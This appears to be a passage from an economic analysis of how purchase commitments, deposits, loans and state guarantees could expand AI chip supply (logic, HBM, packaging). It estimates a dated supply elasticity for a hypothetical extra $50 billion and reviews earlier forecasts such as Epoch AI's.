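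Money can affect a decision to build by raising the profit from a busy fab or reducing the loss from an idle one. The next table applies several kinds of funding to the hypothetical $12.5 billion fab.

| Kind of money | Assumption | How often the fab must be full |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 52% |
| Higher prices | 20% more per wafer, for as long as the fab is busy | 42% |
| Prepayment | Buyer loses a $3 billion deposit if it stops buying for five years | 46% |
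| Purchase commitment | Buyer pays for 40% of output even if it doesn't need the wafers | 11% |
| Buyer-owned tools | Buyer pays for the tools and gets the money back through lower prices when the fab is busy | 22% |
| Cheap loan | $12.5 billion at 2 percentage points below the market rate | 47% |
| State guarantee | Government pays half the fixed costs of an empty year | 35% |

The table shows why protection against a slump can be worth more to a chipmaker than a large price rise, provided the buyer can still pay when the slump comes. It doesn't rank the options by value for money, because the sizes are arbitrary.

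Memory prices have risen far more than 20%, and makers are investing more. Bloomberg's March report implied capital spending of more than $35 billion for Micron's 2027 fiscal year. By the end of September, Micron planned to spend about $25 billion in the first half and more than that in the second, for a total of over $50 billion. Most of the increase is for new buildings. But high prices lead a company to build only if it expects them to last until the fab opens. Otherwise, a buyer who offers more gets memory that another buyer would have received.

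**Purchase commitments.** Micron's chief financial officer, Mark Murphy, gave long-term contracts as a reason for the higher spending, because they show how much customers will need in later years. Micron announced the first 16 in June. They run for five years, from 2026 to 2030, set minimum and maximum prices, and are "take-or-pay", so customers have to pay for the agreed volume even if they don't want it (Fortune, 2026). S&P Global reports that they guarantee Micron at least $100 billion in revenue.

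By September, Micron had signed 26 such contracts worth about $150 billion, some running to 2031. Spread over about four and a half years, that is $33 billion a year, which is more than twice Micron's revenue in fiscal 2023 but only about 15% of its annual revenue at the latest quarterly rate. The contracts therefore protect Micron from a repeat of the last slump but leave it exposed to a fall from the present peak. Prices rose at the same time, so it's impossible to say how much of the extra capex Micron would have approved without the contracts.

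SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 customers that cover more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity and usually run for five years. 董 reports that these agreements include deposits and an agreed price range. Samsung has signed contracts with 10 large customers, is negotiating with another 10 and wants contracts for 60–70% of its 2030 capacity.

The dates of these contracts matter more than their size. A contract for memory in 2027 determines who gets the output of fabs that already exist. A contract for 2028 may lead SK hynix to install tools in its first Yongin fab sooner. Only contracts for about 2029 onwards can pay for a fab that a company has not yet decided to build.

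A large demand target is worth little to a chipmaker without a commitment to buy, as OpenAI's agreements with Samsung and SK hynix show. In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent for the two companies to supply its Stargate data centres, with a target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. Press reports at the time put that at about 40% of the world's DRAM capacity. The companies announced no price, deposit or minimum purchase, and letters of intent usually don't oblige anyone to buy or sell.

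SK hynix still had no plans for a new fab in March 2026. It approved two in August, after it had begun signing five-year contracts. This timing suggests that binding contracts and higher prices did more than OpenAI's letters to change the company's plans. Neither SK hynix nor Samsung names the customers in its long-term contracts, so it is unclear whether OpenAI is one of them. Deliveries as large as the original target would have left too little DRAM for everyone else.

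Customers backed Micron's first 16 contracts with $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the customer doesn't. The total had reached $32 billion by September, or about 21% of the contracts' value. Deposits make it expensive for customers to exaggerate their needs, so the producer gets better information about demand. But Micron can spend the money on anything, and it already has more cash than it wants to invest, so a deposit on its own secures a place in the queue rather than extra capacity.

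A smaller supplier may need the cash, but the buyer then takes a serious risk. In 2023, the Japanese chipmaker Renesas paid a $2 billion deposit to Wolfspeed, an American maker of silicon carbide wafers for power chips, as part of a ten-year supply agreement. The deposit helped pay for Wolfspeed's expansion, but sales were weaker than expected. Wolfspeed filed for bankruptcy in June 2025, and Renesas took a large loss. For AI chips, deposits like this make more sense for suppliers of glass cloth or substrates than for the large memory makers.

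**Buyer-owned tools.** SK hynix's customers have reportedly offered to buy EUV machines for it, though no terms are public. Such a deal would spare SK hynix the largest fixed cost of a new fab and help it fill empty cleanrooms sooner. But ASML can make only a limited number of machines, so before 2029 the customers would mostly be taking them from other chipmakers. Terafab could go further, with a customer paying for an entire fab and TSMC running it.

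Cheap loans will hardly change how much a company as rich as SK hynix builds in total. In December 2024, the US government agreed to provide up to $458 million in grants and up to $500 million in loans for the company's packaging plant in Indiana. The loan is less than 1% of the cash SK hynix held in September 2026. Grants can lead a company to build in a more expensive country, and cheap loans could matter more to Intel or to a supplier with little cash.

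**State guarantees.** A government could promise to pay part of a fab's costs in a slump or to buy its output at a minimum price. The US Department of Defense made a similar deal in July 2025 with MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. It guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for its main magnet material for ten years, and buyers for the entire output of a new magnet factory, also for ten years. A minimum price is harder to set for chips, because the cost of a gigabyte of memory falls with each generation and a fixed price would soon be too high. A government could instead pay for unused capacity, as in the table.

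Purchase commitments and guarantees are the most likely to change a producer's decision to build, if they last beyond 2029 and the producer trusts the buyer to pay. Their effect is still uncertain, because a producer can sign a contract for output from a fab it would have built anyway. A funder can reduce that risk by making payment depend on a specific addition to the producer's existing plan, such as an extra cleanroom with a fixed opening date, and by ordering the tools for it at the same time.

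## Estimating how much output an extra sum buys, and when

A funder who offers a purchase guarantee needs to know how many more accelerators the guarantee will produce, and by what date. To find out, the funder needs two forecasts each for logic, HBM and packaging, one with the guarantee and one without.

### The method

1. Fix the baseline. List the capacity that producers already plan, with a date for the output of each project. All of it would exist without the money.
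2. Date the commitment. Lead times start when a contract binds the funder and the producer places its orders. An announcement or a letter of intent doesn't start them.
3. For each part, estimate how much the money adds by the end of each year, allowing for construction, tools, the ramp and production time.
4. Convert each part into the number of accelerators it could supply and take the smallest.
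5. Subtract whatever the money loses to higher prices, and any output that it takes from other buyers.

The result can then be written as a supply elasticity with a date:

E(T) = (percentage change in output in year T against baseline) ÷ (percentage change in committed spending)

Step 4 has to be repeated for every year because the scarcest part changes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in its *Methodology* that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 98% of the world's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024, but 84% a year later, after TSMC had expanded. Over the same year, their share of HBM rose from less than two-thirds to 97%. Extra money for packaging would therefore have raised output at the start of 2025 but done little by the end of the year.

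The same data show how much step 5 can matter. The four companies used $12.1 billion of HBM in 2024, or 67% of an $18 billion market. In 2025 they used $31.5 billion, or 90% of a $35 billion market. If their share had stayed at 67%, they would have used about $23.5 billion. So about $8 billion of their $19.4 billion increase, or about two-fifths, came from a larger share of the market rather than its growth. US export controls had shut Chinese buyers out of much of the market.

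Higher prices can absorb even more. IT-Online reports that the research firm Gartner forecasts a 247% rise in DRAM revenue in 2026. If makers ship 15% more bits, the average price per bit triples, and a buyer must triple its budget to get the same amount of memory.

### Published evidence on supply elasticity

There seems to be no published estimate of the supply elasticity of leading-edge logic, HBM or advanced packaging. The nearest econometric evidence covers American manufacturing as a whole. *Burning the Bridge* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI agents, reports a study by Christoph Boehm and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar, who measured how much prices rise when demand from outside an industry pushes up its output. At median utilisation, 1% more output raised prices by about 0.3%, an elasticity of 3.3. At high utilisation, it raised them by 0.45% to 0.61%, an elasticity of 1.6 to 2.2.

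Chip output responds far less than that when fabs are full. The DRAM figures for the third quarter of 2026 gave a ratio of between 0.01 and 0.2. The gap between price and output growth was just as wide earlier in the year. The newsletter writer Perera relays TrendForce figures that put the rise in contract prices for ordinary DRAM at 93% to 98% in the first quarter, with another 58% to 63% forecast for the second. Together these would triple the price in six months. TrendForce expected output in 2026 to grow mainly through newer processes, with few extra wafers.

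The shortage of 2020 and 2021, which mostly affected older chips, followed the same pattern. The U.S. Department of Commerce found that fabs had run at more than 90% of capacity since the second quarter of 2020, and that the main bottleneck was a lack of wafer capacity. With their lines full, chipmakers had no quick way to increase output.

Over several years, the supply response can be large, and it tends to arrive all at once. The U.S. International Trade Commission studied the DRAM market in 1998, when Micron accused Taiwanese companies of selling below a fair price. American consumption of DRAM, measured in bits, had nearly quadrupled between 1995 and 1997, yet prices collapsed because world capacity grew even faster. The commission noted that each new fab adds a large block of capacity while demand grows smoothly, so the market is almost never in balance. The measured elasticity will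 be close to zero just before a group of fabs opens and could be above 1 a year later.

Research on subsidies examines where companies build fabs rather than how much total output extra money buys. Zhuo and Tiew, in *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing*, used quarterly data on investment at individual fabs and a sample of foundry orders from 2004 to 2015 to model how foundries compete for contracts. They then simulated moving one of TSMC's Taiwanese fabs to the United States. The move required an extra $1.2 billion in investment, and TSMC's profit fell by $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion unless the United States imposed tariffs. They also cite a 2020 projection that a $50 billion American subsidy could lead to 19 new fabs. That projection also concerns location, and a fab that moves from Taiwan to Arizona adds nothing to world supply, so it is little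 help in estimating how much extra capacity $50 billion would buy.

Models of AI progress mostly assume, rather than estimate, how supply responds to extra money. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the supply of computing hardware an adjustment cost with an exponent of 4, compared with 2 for ordinary capital. If the extra cost is proportional to the pace of expansion raised to that power, doubling the pace multiplies the cost by 16 for computing hardware and by 4 for ordinary capital. The model also assumes that supply needs about two years to adjust, based on VerWey's construction times, which leave out the time needed to ramp up production after a plant is built. Both the exponent and the two-year delay are reasonable, but neither comes from observing how chipmakers respond to money.

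Over a decade, a shortage of skilled staff may limit chip production more than a shortage of money. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that, because of staff shortages, the world is unlikely to have built enough chips by 2034 for more than 10^36 operations in total, though they still expect production to grow a great deal.

### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast and what happened

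The best-known forecast of AI chip supply, Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, projected that production of AI GPUs would grow by 30% to 100% a year. In its median forecast, the chips available for AI training by 2030 would equal 100 million of Nvidia's H100, the leading accelerator of 2023, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. Epoch AI based the growth rates on packaging and HBM, which it considered the two main constraints, and expected the supply of logic wafers to be sufficient.

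| | Figure used in 2024 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS, end of 2024 | 33,000–35,000 wafers a month | 35,000–40,000 |
| CoWoS, end of 2026 | About 87,000, at 60% growth a year | 120,000–140,000 |
| HBM volume | 45% growth a year | Roughly 50–85% growth in 2026 |
| Leading-edge wafers | 5–20% growth a year | About 53% growth in 2025 |

Packaging capacity has grown faster than forecast. Growth of 100% a year, the top of the forecast range, would have taken CoWoS from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 116,000 at the end of 2026, and TSMC is likely to end 2026 with more than that. Even people who follow the industry closely kept underestimating this growth. Epoch AI, for example, still expected 90,000 to 110,000 in a later database. The number of accelerators grew more slowly than wafer capacity because the packages became larger.

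If HBM cost $12 to $15 a gigabyte in 2025, that year's $35 billion market amounted to 2.3 billion to 2.9 billion gigabytes. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply demand of about 4.3 billion gigabytes in 2026, which is 50% to 85% more. HBM volume therefore probably grew faster than the 45% a year that Epoch had cited, although part of the growth came from wafers that would otherwise have been used for ordinary DRAM.

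The wafer forecast was the furthest off. Epoch later divided TSMC's revenue from N3 and N5 by an assumed price per wafer, which gives 2.2 million wafers in 2024 and 3.4 million in 2025. It held prices constant, so any price rise would make the growth look larger than it was. But SemiAnalysis's separate count of N3 wafers for 2025, about 1.2 million, is 7% below Epoch's. TSMC had idle lines to fill in early 2024 and could move tools between nodes. The forecast relied on TSMC's capacity across all nodes, which had grown much more slowly.

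Despite that growth, Epoch's main mistake was misjudging which part would run short. Epoch later estimated that the four AI companies used only about 10% of advanced logic wafers in 2025, so wafers looked plentiful. Within a year, nearly all the main accelerators moved to N3, and AI chips of all kinds went on to take just under 60% of N3 output. A forecast based only on total advanced wafers would have missed this demand for N3.

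Later reports kept the forecast's conclusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing at their current rate until 2030, if investment continues. This is partly because one company can own 10% to 40% of the world's AI chips, so the largest developers can grow faster than the total supply. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also expects growth to continue, but lists a shortage of chips among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Both reports are useful for step 1 because they describe the path that supply is on, but a funder still has to work out how far extra money would change that path.

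The 2024 forecast does contain one relevant estimate. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capex grew by about 15% a year and its total wafer capacity by about 8%. Dividing capacity growth by capex growth gives a long-run elasticity of roughly 0.5. Epoch AI used this ratio to suggest that if TSMC's capex grew by 50% a year, its capacity might grow by 27%. The ratio covers all of TSMC's nodes, old and new. Capex rose partly because each generation of fab costs more per wafer, so the ratio would probably have been higher if costs had stayed the same.

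### Responses from 2023 to 2026

A similar calculation for the AI boom gives very different answers for the three parts:

| Part | Growth in capacity or output | Growth in annual capex | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: TSMC's N5 and N3 capacity | 95% | 104% (TSMC) | 0.9 |
| HBM: bits | 420–550% | About 290% (Micron) | 1.5–1.9 |
| Packaging: TSMC's CoWoS capacity | About 800% | 104% (TSMC) | 7.7 |

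*Capex growth is from 2023 to the 2026 plan. HBM growth is from the first quarter of 2024 to the 2026 average, at $12 to $15 a gigabyte in 2024. Logic growth assumes 25% a year.*

The order is believable, because packaging plants are cheap and quick to build and memory makers could switch existing lines to HBM. But the numbers are not elasticities, and a funder who treated them as elasticities would greatly overestimate how much output extra money buys.

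The ratio of capacity growth to capex growth depends heavily on which years of capex are counted. Most of the capacity that TSMC opened by 2026 came from money it had spent in earlier years. If capex is measured a year earlier, from 2022 to 2025, it grew by only 13%, and the ratio for logic rises from 0.9 to about 7.5, so the ratio is of little use as a measure. The deeper problem is that capex adds to existing capacity, so TSMC would have gained capacity even with a flat budget. Dividing by the budget's growth attributes all of the gain to the extra money.

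Another flaw in the packaging ratio is that it uses TSMC's total capex, because TSMC doesn't publish what it spent on packaging in 2023. If packaging's share of the budget rose, packaging spending grew by more than 104% and the true ratio is lower. Micron is also a poor proxy for all three HBM makers.

Prices rose too. At the $20,000 per wafer that Epoch assumes, TSMC's N3 revenue of about $15.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would mean 257,000 wafers a month, but Zeng put TSMC's target for N3 capacity at 165,000 a month. Higher prices or a more expensive mix of wafers must explain much of the difference.

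Finally, chipmakers spent more because they expected demand to grow. Many of these projects would have gone ahead regardless of who offered to pay. To measure a true elasticity, an economist would need a case in which spending rose for a reason unrelated to expected demand, such as a subsidy that only some companies received.

### An extra $50 billion

Suppose a funder commits an extra $50 billion on 1 January 2027. The money pays for buildings and tools, and the funder guarantees to buy the output, so producers don't have to fear a slump. The example measures output in Rubin accelerators because the needs of later accelerators are uncertain.

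| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | $500,000 per wafer a month | TSMC's budget and planned capacity |
| HBM | $330,000 per wafer a month | Cost of SK hynix's first Yongin fab, plus a guess of $70,000 for TSVs, stacking and testing |
| Packaging | $135,000 per wafer a month | TSMC's budget and planned capacity |
| Rubins per N3 wafer | 9 | Between Chiam and colleagues' 6.4 and the 12 to 13 implied by die size and yield |
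| Rubins per HBM wafer | 3 | DRAM bits per wafer and a wafer-area ratio of 3 to 4 |
| Rubins per CoWoS wafer | 10 | Interposers of 5.5 reticles |

At these costs, a balanced split is about $16 billion for 32,000 logic wafers a month, $30 billion for 90,000 HBM wafers a month and $4 billion for 30,000 packaging wafers a month. HBM would limit output to 270,000 Rubins a month.

The real gain will be smaller and later. Extra demand raises the price of tools and labour, and some of the money will fund projects that producers would have paid for themselves, or buy machines that would have gone to another producer's fab. The percentages below are judgements, since nobody has measured them. The dates follow from Wei's rule for new fabs and SK hynix's published schedules.

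| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money left after price rises | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Share of that which adds new capacity | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| Resulting share of the simple estimate | About 25% | About 50% | About 80% |
| New N3 fab opens | January 2030 | July 2029 | January 2029 |
| New memory cleanroom opens | November 2029 | May 2029 | November 2028 |

The N3 fab follows the same ramp as the earlier example, reaching full capacity 15 months after opening. The wafers it finishes at the end of a year are those it started in the third quarter. Before the fab opens, upgrades and productivity gains at existing fabs add 1,000 wafers a month in the middle case and up to 3,000 in the high case.

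The first tested HBM stacks come 10 to 12 months after a cleanroom opens. Counting from then, a quarter of the new capacity is running immediately, half after eight months and all of it after 15.

The guarantee also affects memory sooner. SK hynix's first Yongin cleanroom has room for about 60,000 wafers a month, but the first tool orders cover only 20,000. With a guaranteed buyer, the company could immediately order more tools with its own money. The middle case assumes that this adds 8,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028 and 15,000 by the end of 2029, and the high case assumes 24,000 in both years. The gain disappears by the end of 2030 because SK hynix hopes to have filled the whole fab by the middle of that year anyway.

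For packaging, half the tools go into finished buildings and start producing in early 2028. The other half need new buildings and start in 2029.

| Added by the end of | Case | Logic wafers a month | HBM wafers a month | Packaging wafers a month | Rubins a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | High | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2028 | Low | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
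| | Middle | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| | High | 3,000 | 24,000 | 12,000 | 27,000 |
| 2029 | Low | 0 | 0 | 8,000 | 0 |
| | Middle | 4,200 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 38,000 |
| | High | 16,300 | 42,000 | 24,000 | 126,000 |
| 2030 | Low | 4,200 | 5,600 | 8,000 | 17,000 |
| | Middle | 14,400 | 22,500 | 15,000 | 68,000 |
| | High | 28,600 | 72,000 | 24,000 | 216,000 |

The last column assumes that supplies of the three parts would be in balance without the extra money, so making an additional accelerator requires more of all three. It shows the rate of accelerator production that the parts could support. Finished accelerators follow about two months later, after packaging.

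In the middle case, the $50 billion produces just under a million extra Rubins by the end of 2030. Output is still rising then because the new memory cleanrooms are only half full. It eventually reaches about 135,000 a month. Even in the high case, new capacity yields very few chips before 2029.

Calculating E(T) from these numbers requires baselines for spending and output. The four main producers were on course to spend at least $212 billion in 2027: about $75 billion at TSMC, $50 billion at Micron, and at least $87 billion at SK hynix and Samsung combined, matching their 2026 total. An extra $50 billion is therefore an increase of about 24%. TrendForce's forecast that HBM will take 30% of DRAM wafers at the end of 2027 implies roughly 510,000 HBM wafers a month, enough for 1.5 million Rubins. If HBM output grows by 19% a year, Omdia's forecast for growth in DRAM demand, it will be enough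 for 1.8 million Rubins a month at the end of 2028, 2.2 million in 2029 and 2.6 million in 2030.

| End of year | E(T), low | E(T), middle | E(T), high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2028 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 2029 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 2030 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 |

These are well below Epoch's long-run ratio of 0.5, partly because the $50 billion is a single payment while TSMC's capex rose year after year. A funder who added 24% to the industry's spending every year would get a higher E(T) by 2030, as long as toolmakers and builders could keep up.

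### Which assumption matters most

If all $50 billion went into packaging, it would pay for capacity of about 370,000 wafers a month, nearly three times TSMC's estimated packaging capacity at the end of 2026. If supplies of logic dies, memory and packaging were already in balance, this would add no accelerators, because there would be no extra logic dies or memory to package.

The estimate is much higher if packaging turns out to be the scarcest part. If packaging holds output 10% below what the supply of logic and HBM would allow at the end of 2028, removing that shortfall would add up to 180,000 Rubins a month, 20 times as many as in the middle case. This would require only about 18,000 more packaging wafers a month, at a cost of roughly $2.4 billion. Investors cited by TrendForce expected a 10% gap between packaging supply and demand at the end of 2026, but such a gap doesn't mean that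 finished dies and memory stacks are waiting to be packaged.

The queue for EUV machines could also limit how fast the money adds capacity. The logic and HBM capacity in the example needs about 17 machines, or 15% of the 110 that ASML was considering for 2028. The new orders would wait behind some large existing ones. *Memory Chipmakers Aren't Spending Too Much—They're Spending Too Little* (Global Semi Research, 2026) reports that SK hynix alone had committed more than $8 billion to EUV equipment by the spring of 2026, enough for nearly 30 machines at the 2025 average price.

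If ASML cannot build more machines than planned before 2031, every machine for the new fabs is one that another chipmaker would have received. The only extra logic output is then the 1,000 wafers a month from existing fabs, and memory makers can supply enough high-bandwidth memory for it by switching about 3,000 wafers a month from ordinary DRAM. If machines instead arrive as soon as a cleanroom is ready, the share of the money that adds new capacity might rise from 60% to 85%.

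| Middle case, extra Rubins a month | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money split between the three parts | 9,000 | 38,000 | 68,000 |
| All in packaging, parts in balance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All in packaging, packaging 10% short | Up to 180,000 | Up to 220,000 | Up to 260,000 |
| No EUV machines beyond ASML's plans | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| EUV machines arrive when needed | 9,000 | 45,000 | 98,000 |

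The estimate depends most on identifying the scarcest part. The supply of EUV machines comes second, and it makes no difference before 2029 because the new fabs wouldn't be open. A funder could therefore pay for a small packaging expansion first, if there is good evidence of dies waiting to be packaged, and place the larger orders for fabs and tools at the same time. Spending in stages limits the risk but can cause delays. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will want to see results before each large increase in spending, and that longer lead times make them wait longer for those results.

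### Common errors

It is easy to count announced capacity as additional by mistake. SK hynix approved its second Yongin fab in August 2026. A funder who signs a contract for that fab's output in January 2027 may secure a supply of memory, but the contract adds nothing to E(T) because the fab would have been built anyway. The same applies to the four or more Arizona plants that TSMC announced in July, unless the money makes them open sooner.

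Forecasters also mistakenly count a cleanroom's full capacity as output as soon as it opens. For SK hynix's first Yongin cleanroom, which opens in February 2027, such a forecast would be about a year too early and three times what the tools ordered so far could produce.

The last error is to add the three parts together. In the middle case for the end of 2030, the extra logic is enough for 130,000 Rubins a month, the extra HBM for 68,000 and the extra packaging for 150,000. Adding them gives 348,000, about five times the 68,000 that could be built, because each Rubin needs all three.
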